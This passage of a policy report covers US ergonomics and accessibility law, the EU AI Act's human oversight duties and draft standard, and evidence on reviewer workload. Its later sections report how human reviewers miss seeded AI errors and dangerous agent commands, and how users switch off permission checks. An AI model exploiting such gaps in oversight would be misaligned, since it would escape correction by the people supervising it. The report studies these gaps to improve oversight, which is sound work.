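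The irregular pattern Hadler described in NIOSH's 1999 lifting study was real, and probably arose because injured workers had left the heaviest jobs. It makes a safe limit harder to locate, but it does not suggest that heavy lifting is harmless. In January 2001 the National Academy of Sciences published a review, requested by Congress, which found that physical demands at work contribute to musculoskeletal disorders and that well-designed job changes can reduce them. The scientific case for some kind of action was therefore good, but it did not prove that OSHA had chosen the right trigger levels or duties.

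OSHA's ergonomics rule, which was later repealed, took effect on 16 January 2001, four days before a new president took office. In Mondaq's *Assessing OSHA's New Ergonomic Standard*, employers' lawyers complained that OSHA had rushed to publish it before Congress could block the funding or the disputed election was settled. But publishing it so late left it vulnerable to the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress cancel a recent rule by simple majorities with the president's signature. A rule issued late in one Congress can be challenged in the next.

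The Senate voted to cancel the rule by 56 to 44 on 6 March and the House by 223 to 206 the following day, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute. The rule would have survived if nine House members had switched sides. In *Statement on Signing Legislation To Repeal Federal Ergonomics Regulations*, Bush (2001) objected to billions of dollars in costs for "uncertain benefits" and to overwhelming compliance problems. Employers' first duties were not due until October, so Congress cancelled the rule before anyone could learn its actual cost.

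The resolution, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107-5* (2001), is one sentence long, but it does more than an ordinary repeal because the 1996 Act forbids an agency to issue a rule that is "substantially the same" as a cancelled one unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking* (2003) listed how broadly this bar applies among the Act's unresolved questions, so an agency could spend another eight years on a rule before a court ruled that it had no power to issue it.

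Lawyers have since suggested ways around the bar on substantially similar rules. *A Cost-Benefit Interpretation of the "Substantially Similar" Hurdle* (Finkel and Sullivan, 2011) proposes interpreting the bar in terms of costs and benefits, which would help a new rule with a clearly better balance of the two. After Congress cancelled a broad privacy order from the Federal Communications Commission in 2017, a federal appeals court held that judges should compare any new rule with the cancelled order as a whole. The law firm Ogletree Deakins thinks this gives OSHA a defensible basis for a materially different ergonomics rule, though Congress could still legislate against one. A rule limited to lifting patients in hospitals, for example, might have a better chance than another economy-wide rule.

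OSHA has not issued a replacement. It can still use the general workplace duty against the worst ergonomic hazards, one employer at a time.

### From voluntary web guidelines to law

Web accessibility standards took longer to become legally binding. The World Wide Web Consortium, an international body that develops technical standards for the web, writes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) but cannot force anyone to follow them. Most of the guidelines are design criteria that a tester can check, such as text descriptions for images and a minimum contrast between text and background.

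The minimum contrast for text is based on measurements of human vision. Contrast ratios run from 1, for identical colours, to 21, for black on white. Earlier display standards recommended at least 3 for people with normal sight. People with moderately reduced vision (about 20/40) need roughly one and a half times as much contrast, so the guidelines require 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 for ordinary text. Choosing 20/40 vision as the level to protect was a judgment, but a designer can check whether a page meets the 4.5 ratio in seconds.

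The US government first applied such requirements to itself. In 1998 Congress strengthened Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy and use accessible technology. The standards that took effect in 2001 borrowed from the first version of WCAG, and a 2017 revision adopted version 2.0 directly. Software companies had a commercial reason to comply if they wanted federal contracts, but those with no federal customers could ignore the standards. Agencies were exempt where compliance would impose an undue burden, and if no product on the market fully complied, they could buy the one that came closest.

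Extending the guidelines to state and local governments took much longer. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) recounts notices in 2010 and 2016, a withdrawal in 2017 and a new proposal in 2023, which drew about 345 comments. The final rule, issued under the Americans with Disabilities Act in April 2024, adopted WCAG 2.1 at Level AA, its middle level of strictness. It also covers websites and apps that governments provide through contractors.

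Governments serving at least 50,000 people originally had until 24 April 2026. Four days before that date, the department postponed it by a year. The deadlines are now:

- 26 April 2027 for governments serving 50,000 people or more.
- 26 April 2028 for smaller ones and for special districts, which are local bodies with a limited purpose, such as water supply.

Nordqvist's *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (2026) confirmed both dates at the end of November. The dates may change again, because the National Association of Counties' *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is looking for ways to make compliance cheaper.

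Schools, universities and small governments had told federal officials that they lacked the money and skilled staff to finish in time. The department agreed that it had overestimated their capacity, and also how much technology would help. In its judgment, generative AI could not yet repair inaccessible content reliably at scale, and local governments were using AI to produce more content that might be inaccessible. Disability organisations answered that the rule had been through 14 years of consideration and compromise, and that a government facing an undue burden had a legal defence. The department replied that preparing this defence also takes time and money.

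The department also argued that the rule's requirements can change without notice. The rule incorporates the June 2018 edition of WCAG 2.1, which links to explanatory pages that the consortium keeps updating, and the department claimed that these pages alter the requirements. This goes too far, since the consortium presents the pages as explanation and the rule binds governments only to the 2018 text. But a banner on that edition marks it as outdated, and a web manager in a small town could easily be confused about which text is the law. Writing a fixed edition of a technical standard into law gives people fair notice of their duties, but the law falls behind when the standard is updated.

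Private plaintiffs can sue under the 2024 rule and recover their legal fees, which makes enforcement less dependent on the government's priorities. Private suits can also make enforcement uneven. Nakata (2026), in *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, reviewed three recent digital accessibility cases and concluded that the outcome depends on where the plaintiff files.

### What 27 years of legal force achieved

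Compliance with Section 508 is better measured, because Congress now requires the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much federal purchasing, to report on it every year. In GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, agencies scored an average of only 1.96 out of 5 for conformance, and only 37 percent of their most viewed public web pages fully met the standard. The most common faults included missing text descriptions for images and low contrast, which are among the easiest to prevent.

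A year earlier the figure for the most visited public sites was 23 percent, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA's latest Section 508 assessment*. GSA warns against treating the difference as progress, because fewer agencies took part in 2025 and the reporting rules changed.

The agencies also test and report on themselves, which makes the figures hard to interpret. Of the public pages they tested, 72 percent fully conformed, but they had tested only 37 percent of the roughly 1.7 million pages they counted, so they had shown conformance for about 27 percent of the total. The equivalent figure for electronic documents is below 10 percent. About a third of agencies could not estimate how many public pages they had. GSA found that agencies that test more of their technology tend to report lower conformance, so penalizing agencies for low reported rates would give them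 a reason to test less.

The purchasing figures help explain the gap between law and practice. Agencies scored 3.44 out of 5 for building accessibility into their purchasing, but fewer than 30 percent almost always checked that what suppliers delivered conformed. Twenty of the 60 agencies had fairly good procedures but poor results. GSA asked Congress to strengthen enforcement and to have agencies independently validate their most used public services.

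The guidelines are mainly design criteria, and a page can meet all of them while a blind person still struggles to complete a benefits application on it. Detecting such problems requires testing with disabled users, and most agencies told GSA that they do not run such tests before releasing their technology.

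## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and its draft technical standard

The US accessibility rule copied a technical standard into law, so cities are legally required to meet its contrast ratio of 4.5. The EU AI Act instead requires providers to design certain AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and leaves the details to a voluntary technical standard. Most companies will probably follow the standard, because if they do, an authority would have to prove that their product breaks the law. The standard is still a draft, but if the European Commission accepts it, its clauses on reaction time, overload and automation bias will carry considerable legal weight.

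### What providers and deployers must do

The oversight duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that already need approval. Others are used for purposes listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring, education, policing and decisions on public benefits. A benefits officer who checks an AI recommendation would be an overseer under the Act. A worker who approves an AI agent's actions would count as one only if the agent served a listed use, such as ranking job applicants. Companion chatbots generally fall outside these duties.

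Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build the safeguards into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
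- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

The Act adds a safeguard for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Those are some of the most obvious uses of the technology, so the exemption could cover more cases than the requirement.

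Under Article 26, the deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that following the instructions could create a serious enough risk. A large company that breaches either article can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

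*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric. The provider must enable reviewers to stay aware of the bias, while Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not mention it. Yet the deployer decides how many cases reviewers get, how long their shifts last and whether managers disapprove of those who disagree with the system. A provider that designs a good screen for a benefits office may have no say over any of these conditions.

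### Which duties an inspector could test

Several countries outside the EU already legally require human involvement in automated decisions, though their requirements are less specific than the Act's. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) names Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa. It also argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check whether oversight is effective. The difficulty varies considerably between phrases of the Act.

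| Requirement | A possible test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the system in a safe state | Press stop at every stage of a task and inspect the result | What counts as safe when a task is half finished |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Try each function on real types of case | Some effects, such as a payment to a fraudster, may be irreversible |
| Interpret the output correctly | Show users outputs whose meaning is known and count correct readings | How many users must be right |
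| Remain aware of automation bias | Question reviewers about it | Whether awareness changes what they do |
| Oversee the system effectively | Seed errors in realistic work and count how many reviewers catch | Which errors, under what workload, and how many catches are enough |
| Have competence, training, authority and support | Check training records and written powers | Whether reviewers have the time to use their powers and feel free to do so |

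An inspector could check most of the first two rows in an afternoon. The row on awareness is harder because "aware" is a weak word. A provider could put a warning about automation bias on the screen and argue that every reviewer is now aware of it, but a reviewer can know about the bias and still show it. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things that human oversight must ensure. The Act's wording is less strict, and a system can meet it without preventing any automation bias.

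"Effectively" is a stronger word, but nobody has defined it numerically. Article 14 is in effect a performance requirement that specifies neither a pass mark nor test conditions. Suppose a provider places 50 wrong recommendations among 1,000 benefit claims, and reviewers catch 35 of them. The provider could call this effective, because all 50 errors would have gone through without the reviewers. The claimants affected by the other 15 errors would disagree, and so might an authority that compared the result with officers who had never seen a recommendation.

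The value of the two-person check depends on the reviewers judging each match "separately". In a hypothetical case where each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches, both will confirm only 4 percent if they judge independently. If the second reviewer can see that the first has agreed and always follows, the figure stays at 20 percent. According to the Act's preamble, it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications. Such logs can prove that two accounts pressed "confirm", but they prove independence only if the software also hid the first answer from the second reviewer.

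### How a voluntary standard gains legal effect

The Act leaves out these details on purpose. Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements". CEN-CENELEC's draft quality management standard, *prEN 18286* (2025), defines these as the results to achieve or the hazards to deal with, without specifying a technical solution. Standards organisations then supply the solutions. The European Commission described this procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

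1. *Request.* The Commission asks European standards organisations to write standards for particular parts of a law. It made its first request on AI in 2023, before the AI Act passed, and replaced it in 2025. Human oversight is one of ten subjects.
2. *Drafting.* Two of those organisations, CEN and CENELEC, gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers and review drafts, but they do not write the standards or vote on them.
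3. *Public enquiry.* National bodies publish the draft, collect comments and vote. As ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains, people and organisations in a member country can comment without belonging to its standards body. To pass, a draft needs the support of enough national members, and those members must represent enough of the population. A second, formal vote normally follows.
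4. *Assessment.* The Commission compares the finished standard with the law and with its own request.
5. *Citation.* If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
6. *Presumption of conformity.* The law then presumes that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

A national government or the European Parliament can still object after citation. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

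The standard is voluntary, but applying it gives a provider a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, this moves the burden of proof to the public authorities, who must disprove conformity. A provider that does not apply the standard has to persuade an authority that its own reading of "effectively" is a good one. Providers of biometric systems have a further incentive, because they can assess their own systems if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards but must pay an outside body to do it if they do not. Providers for the other listed uses assess themselves in either case.

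The European Commission's request for these standards ties the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, so a standard on human oversight can protect a provider under Article 14 but not a deployer under Article 26. The presumption also extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. A weak clause could therefore do more harm than a missing one. If the standard had no clause on overload, an authority could still argue that a system overloaded its reviewers, but if it had one that a provider could satisfy with a paragraph of paperwork, the authority would first have to overcome the presumption.

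The Commission's assessment criteria also affect which human limits a standard can contain. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible, which favours numbers and defined test methods over phrases such as "sufficient time". A third criterion disfavours some numerical limits, because requirements should apply to the product's design and properties, not to a company's competence or resources. A minimum delay before an "approve" button becomes active is a property of the product, but a cap on the number of cases a reviewer handles in an hour depends mostly on how many people the deployer employs.

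The cap could meet opposition on other grounds. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must not regulate working conditions or interfere with collective bargaining. The committee wants to protect workers, but an employer could use the same principle to resist a cap that would protect both its reviewers and the people whose cases they decide.

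### The draft on human oversight

In February 2026, the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 still covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee then split it, and in March the Serbian standards body registered a new Part 3, which ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026) describes as covering transparency and human oversight. By summer, Part 3 covered only human oversight.

The split has already left some official advice out of date. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, issued a non-binding guide on human oversight to help companies until the harmonised standards are available. An edition from before the 2026 changes to the Act referred readers to Part 1, which now covers only logging.

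The German standards body published Part 3 for comment on 7 August 2026. The list of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is free, but the draft itself costs at least €105.20. The list shows which human limits the drafters covered, but not what the clauses require. The clause headed "Reaction timeframe", for example, could contain anything from a fixed number of seconds to a general instruction to consider reaction time.

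The draft standard covers reaction time under risk management, in clause 5.2.2. Suppose an AI system controls the pressure in a city's water pipes. A wrong command can burst a main in 20 seconds, but an operator needs 90 seconds to notice, diagnose and correct the problem. The nuclear standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 would not let designers rely on the operator in such a case. A strong clause in the AI standard would also rule this out, by requiring the provider to compare the time available with the time representative operators need and specifying how to measure both. A weak clause would only require the provider to record an estimate.

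Clause 5.2.4 covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, as it would be in the waterworks. How well it protects people depends on what it requires the provider to do next. The provider could fit a mechanical limit on the pressure, slow the system down or accept that the product is unsuitable for the job. If the provider only had to document the infeasibility, it could use a serious warning as an excuse to carry on.

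Clause 5.2.5 covers overload, and the next clause covers the review of oversight assignments. Providers cannot fully control either, because a deployer may ask one person to watch three systems or clear twice the planned number of cases. But they can state in the instructions for use what workload they tested. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions, so a limit of "no more than 20 files an hour for each reviewer" might bind every customer.

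This is probably the most direct way the Act could make a workload limit legally binding, but it is uncertain. Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures, so an employer could argue that staffing is its own decision. And a provider that stated a low limit would make its product look expensive beside a competitor's that had none. A standard could remove that disadvantage by requiring every provider to test a workload and publish the result.

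The draft divides oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The division is useful because the measures fail in different ways. A person who reviews decisions afterwards may have plenty of time, but some of the harm has already happened. An alert can bring help quickly, but only for faults that the alarm can detect. People get worse at continuous monitoring over time (the vigilance decrement), so a provider that chose it for a highly reliable system would be asking people to do something they are known to do badly.

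The draft standard has two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. The testing clause goes further than the wording of Article 14 and could be the most valuable requirement in the document, but a questionnaire might satisfy it. EASA's objection to relying on questionnaires to evaluate cockpits applies equally to testing whether reviewers agree with a machine too readily. Seeding errors among realistic cases would be a better test.

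Both clauses on automation bias begin on page 21, as do the next two headings, so the testing clause takes up less than a page. Unless it refers to another document, it can hardly contain a test method as complete as NHTSA's for dashboard tasks, so two providers could comply using very different tests.

Stopping and correcting the system should be easier to specify. The draft has separate clauses for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving to a safe state. In a benefits office, an officer might disregard a recommendation by deciding the claim without it, override a refusal by entering an approval, or reverse a refusal the office has already sent. Reversal requires much more of the software, which may have to correct letters, payments and records in other systems. Separate clauses stop a provider from claiming that one button performs all three functions.

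The draft standard devotes about two pages to remote biometric identification. The headings include technical prevention of unreviewed outputs and mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent. Both suggest controls in the software, which is the right place for them, since reviewers on a busy shift can easily ignore an instruction to judge independently. Another clause covers the reviewers' competence. This fits poorly with the Commission's preference for requirements on products, although Article 14 itself requires competent people for this check.

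### Dates and companion standards

The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed high-risk use, such as hiring or public benefits
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates

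According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14 and 26. The preamble to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier than expected burden on companies partly to the late standards. Providers can legally comply without a standard, but legislators moved the deadline partly because the standards were late, which suggests that the standards are less voluntary in practice than in law.

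The Omnibus also softened a general duty on staff training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to support its development. This makes Article 26's separate requirement for competent overseers more important.

The German enquiry on Part 3 closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the result of the vote, so complying with the draft does not yet give a presumption of conformity. Three companion CEN-CENELEC drafts had entered their enquiries in May: *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18229-1* (2026) on logging, and *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity. For the remaining drafts, the table relies on the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces for the committee's inclusiveness group.

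| Standard | Subject | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry began May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry began May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Nearly ready for the Commission's check before enquiry, February 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German enquiry closed 7 October 2026 |
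| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry began May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; quality of datasets | Drafters aimed to submit them to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |

The quality management standard was the first to be finished, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. It covers how a provider organises its work but does not specify what Article 14 requires of a product. Its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, about eight and a half months after the enquiry. If the oversight standard took the same time after its own enquiry, it would gain legal effect in late June 2027. Providers of hiring or benefits systems would then have a little over five months to redesign their products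 and test them with users. One case is weak evidence for a forecast, and providers can start work from the draft, but a late change to a clause could be expensive.

### Speed and closed drafting

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups made final comments. If a draft passed its enquiry, it would skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version.

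Under this arrangement, the standard could go to the Commission without a minimum sample size for the automation-bias test, even if a national body pointed out the omission. Later editions might add a minimum or repeat the omission, as successive editions of MIL-STD-1472 repeated old estimates.

CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary, that the working groups still see every draft, and that the enquiry stays open to all. The quality management draft supports them on the last point. ETUC reports that it failed its enquiry on both the number of members in favour and the population they represented, and drew 1,288 comments. The drafters had to work through the comments before the standard could go further. The enquiry can therefore stop a draft that many countries dislike, but it is much less useful against a single bad clause in a draft that most of them want finished.

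Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, made the complaint about secrecy. It told the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting, and asked for the publication of the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. The European Commission replied that it does not hold the affiliations. The standards bodies' code of conduct also restricts what participants can reveal about who said what. The Commission argued that standards become part of EU law only once they are cited, so the public's right to see a finished standard does not extend to the papers produced while drafting it.

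It also argued that the work needs industry's technical knowledge, and cited a survey which found that more than half of the committee's experts come from civil society, public authorities and universities or are independent. But only 146 of 195 eligible people answered, so the survey cannot rule out an industry majority. In the extreme case, where just over half of the respondents were from outside industry and everyone who did not answer worked in it, people from outside industry would make up about 38 percent of the committee. The number of members from each group also does not show who writes the text.

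In April 2026 the European Ombudsman thanked the Commission for clarifying its role but kept the inquiry open. She noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the EU's highest court has not decided whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's power to require more openness.

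The minutes would be useful for a standard on human limits, whatever one thinks of corporate influence. If the final text set a reaction time of 10 seconds, for example, a deployer would want to know whether the figure came from an experiment, a compromise between two national delegations or the response time of a product already on sale. The committee could publish a short rationale for each number, as Woodson and Coburn did for their proposals, without revealing how any expert voted.

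### Relying on people who may be unable to help

The most serious objection to the law itself is that people may be unable to provide the oversight it requires. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Its report treats people's ability to do this as an assumption that needs examination. If they cannot, adding a reviewer may give an organisation someone to blame without improving its decisions. Experiments on automation bias give some support to this concern.

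Defenders of the Act can answer that oversight is only one of its safeguards. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after those requirements are applied. The preamble, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, where appropriate. On this view, a reviewer who catches a third of the remaining errors is worth having even though two thirds get through.

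That answer works only if the provider has not already counted on the reviewer, as Boeing counted on pilots to correct MCAS. A provider could make the same mistake by assuming that officers will catch 90 percent of wrong refusals and therefore accepting a less accurate model. If officers catch only 30 percent, seven times as many errors reach claimants as the provider expected. The standard should therefore require evidence from tests under reviewers' actual workload before a provider can treat human review as a reduction in risk.

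The EDPS also recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time. Article 26 does not expressly require this, although an authority could read the "necessary support" it requires to include time. Even then, neither the law nor any cited standard currently gives a figure for how much time is enough.

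## How many AI decisions or actions one person can review

Refineries and chemical plants have had published industry guidance since 1999 on how many alarms one operator can handle. An alarm sounds when a pressure or temperature leaves its normal range, and the operator has to act. Someone who approves an AI agent's requests has a similar job, since each request interrupts them and calls for a decision. The alarm limits are therefore a good starting point for limiting reviewers' workload.

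### Alarm limits in control rooms

In July 1994, an explosion struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the previous five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* adds that most of the 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, although many were only informative, and that operators missed information that could have prevented the explosion. HSE recommended that alarms be limited to the number an operator can effectively monitor, and that a plant's ultimate safety not depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

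EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published figures for how many alarms an operator can handle in its Publication 191. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the 1999 values.

| Alarms in ten minutes | EEMUA's judgment |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | The goal in normal operation |
| 2 | Manageable |
| 5 | Probably too demanding |
| Fewer than 10, just after an upset | Manageable |
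| More than 20, just after an upset | Hard to cope with |

The American standard ISA-18.2 adopted similar values of one or two alarms per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in any ten-minute period. Both documents limit the peak rate as well as the average. A plant could meet an average limit over a quiet night and still overwhelm its operator in one bad half-hour.

According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the targets rest largely on the experience of the companies whose staff sat on the committees. Many of the US military's limits on knobs and levers had much the same basis. Users have also interpreted the alarm figures differently. Chemical Engineering describes 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term, while Emerson, which sells control systems, published a table in which 12 is the target and action is called for only above 18.

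About ten years after EEMUA published its numbers, a consortium of plant operators and automation vendors paid Louisiana State University to test them in two experiments. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes the first, in which more than 30 trained students handled alarms on a pipeline simulator for ten minutes at a time. They responded equally quickly at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but significantly more slowly at 20.

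The second experiment, reported in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp, 2011), had 25 pipeline and refinery operators work for an hour at each of several higher alarm rates. At 15 alarms per ten minutes, the operators took about 19 seconds per alarm. At 30, the highest rate, they took almost 26 seconds, but a new alarm arrived every 20 seconds, so a queue formed. They spent less time on minor alarms to leave time for the urgent ones.

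The breaking point in this experiment was therefore about 15 times the rate that EEMUA calls manageable. The Chemical Processing article, co-written by one of the researchers, calls the targets "conservative". However, the participants only had to answer alarms, while real operators also adjust the process, talk to colleagues and write reports. Two alarms at 19 seconds each take up about 6 percent of a ten-minute period, which leaves time for that other work. The article argues that a target for alarm rates should specify how much other work it assumes. So should a target for how many agent requests a programmer can review while trying to write software.

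Some specialists object to focusing on a numerical target. Slaugenhaupt's *From managing to optimizing alarms* argues that effective alarms depend on choosing the right triggers. This is a fair criticism of a manager who meets the target by deleting useful alarms, but the number still helps an inspector see that a system is out of control. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the related international standard, IEC 62682, as "relevant good practice". The listing does not make the standard law, but it gives inspectors a benchmark.

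The alarm figures cannot be applied directly to AI review. An alarm usually has a defined response, and an operator who gets too many visibly falls behind. A reviewer who gets too many AI requests can clear the queue by clicking "approve" faster, which lets bad requests through with the good ones. A limit on review therefore has to depend on how many errors reviewers catch, which response times don't measure.

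### How often reviewers catch an AI system's errors

Medical studies give some of the clearest evidence that a wrong AI answer can mislead an expert. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

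| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated and that the results cannot be applied directly to practice. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate.

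*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn ligament on knee MRI scans, each working both with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance, not of all their readings. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, presents this as a failure of the kind that Article 14 of the EU AI Act anticipates.

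But 45.5 percent is a share of the clinicians' errors, so it does not show how often they were wrong. Suppose a group makes 100 errors without AI and 44 with it, 20 of them from following bad advice. Automation bias then causes 45.5 percent of the errors made with AI, even though the AI has cut total errors by more than half. The figure shows that automation bias is worth reducing, but a hospital cannot use it to decide how many scans a clinician should read in a day.

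Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, directly measured how often people caught defects in AI-written code. They gave 36 people who could program in Python six short tasks each, and an AI agent wrote the code. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks. In the billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants were warned in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

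Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The failures happened at different stages:

- In 6 cases the participant relied on the automatic check alone.
- In 23 cases they made only a general check, such as rerunning the example they had been given.
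- In 5 cases they tested for a plausible problem that was not there.
- In 5 cases their own test exposed the defect and they misread the result.
- In 4 cases they noticed the defect but did not manage to fix it.

A lighter workload might have helped some of the people in the first two groups, but it would probably have done less for those who did not know what to test or could not interpret what they saw. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The success rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen their results. That feedback may have helped, though practice could explain part of the improvement.

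The overall rate of 39 percent depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75 percent of the defects in the easiest task and 8 percent in the hardest. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, so the study provides little evidence about how people search for errors that occur once in a hundred cases.

### Approval requests from coding agents

The largest body of data on approvals comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. By default, the agent used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic acknowledged that this leads to "approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Anthropic later replaced most of these requests with an automatic check and explained why in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

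Users approved 97 percent of permission requests. This alone does not prove carelessness, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent submitted before starting work, which is more revealing. They may have rejected some plans only because they wanted something different, but they were evidently reading them.

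Many users had also avoided the requests. About half of command-line users had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites work suggesting that people also regularly disable warning systems in locomotives, aircraft and process plants, and that each false alarm further reduces trust.

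Anthropic then ran a test with a known right answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

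The decline is the best available sign that the number of requests matters. But even the fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so a rule that stopped every session before the fiftieth request would still have let most of them through. The testers were also working in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people protecting their own files may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because fewer interruptions make its product more attractive.

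Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think the problem gets worse over months as well as within a shift, because people who stop doing a task gradually lose the skill they need to check it. If so, a reviewer could stay within an hourly limit and still get worse at the job over time. The difference between beginners and advanced programmers in the coding study supports this concern, although it does not show that using AI caused anyone to lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, adding deliberate pauses to the software and preserving their professional skills.

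### A shift with 240 cases and a shift with 400

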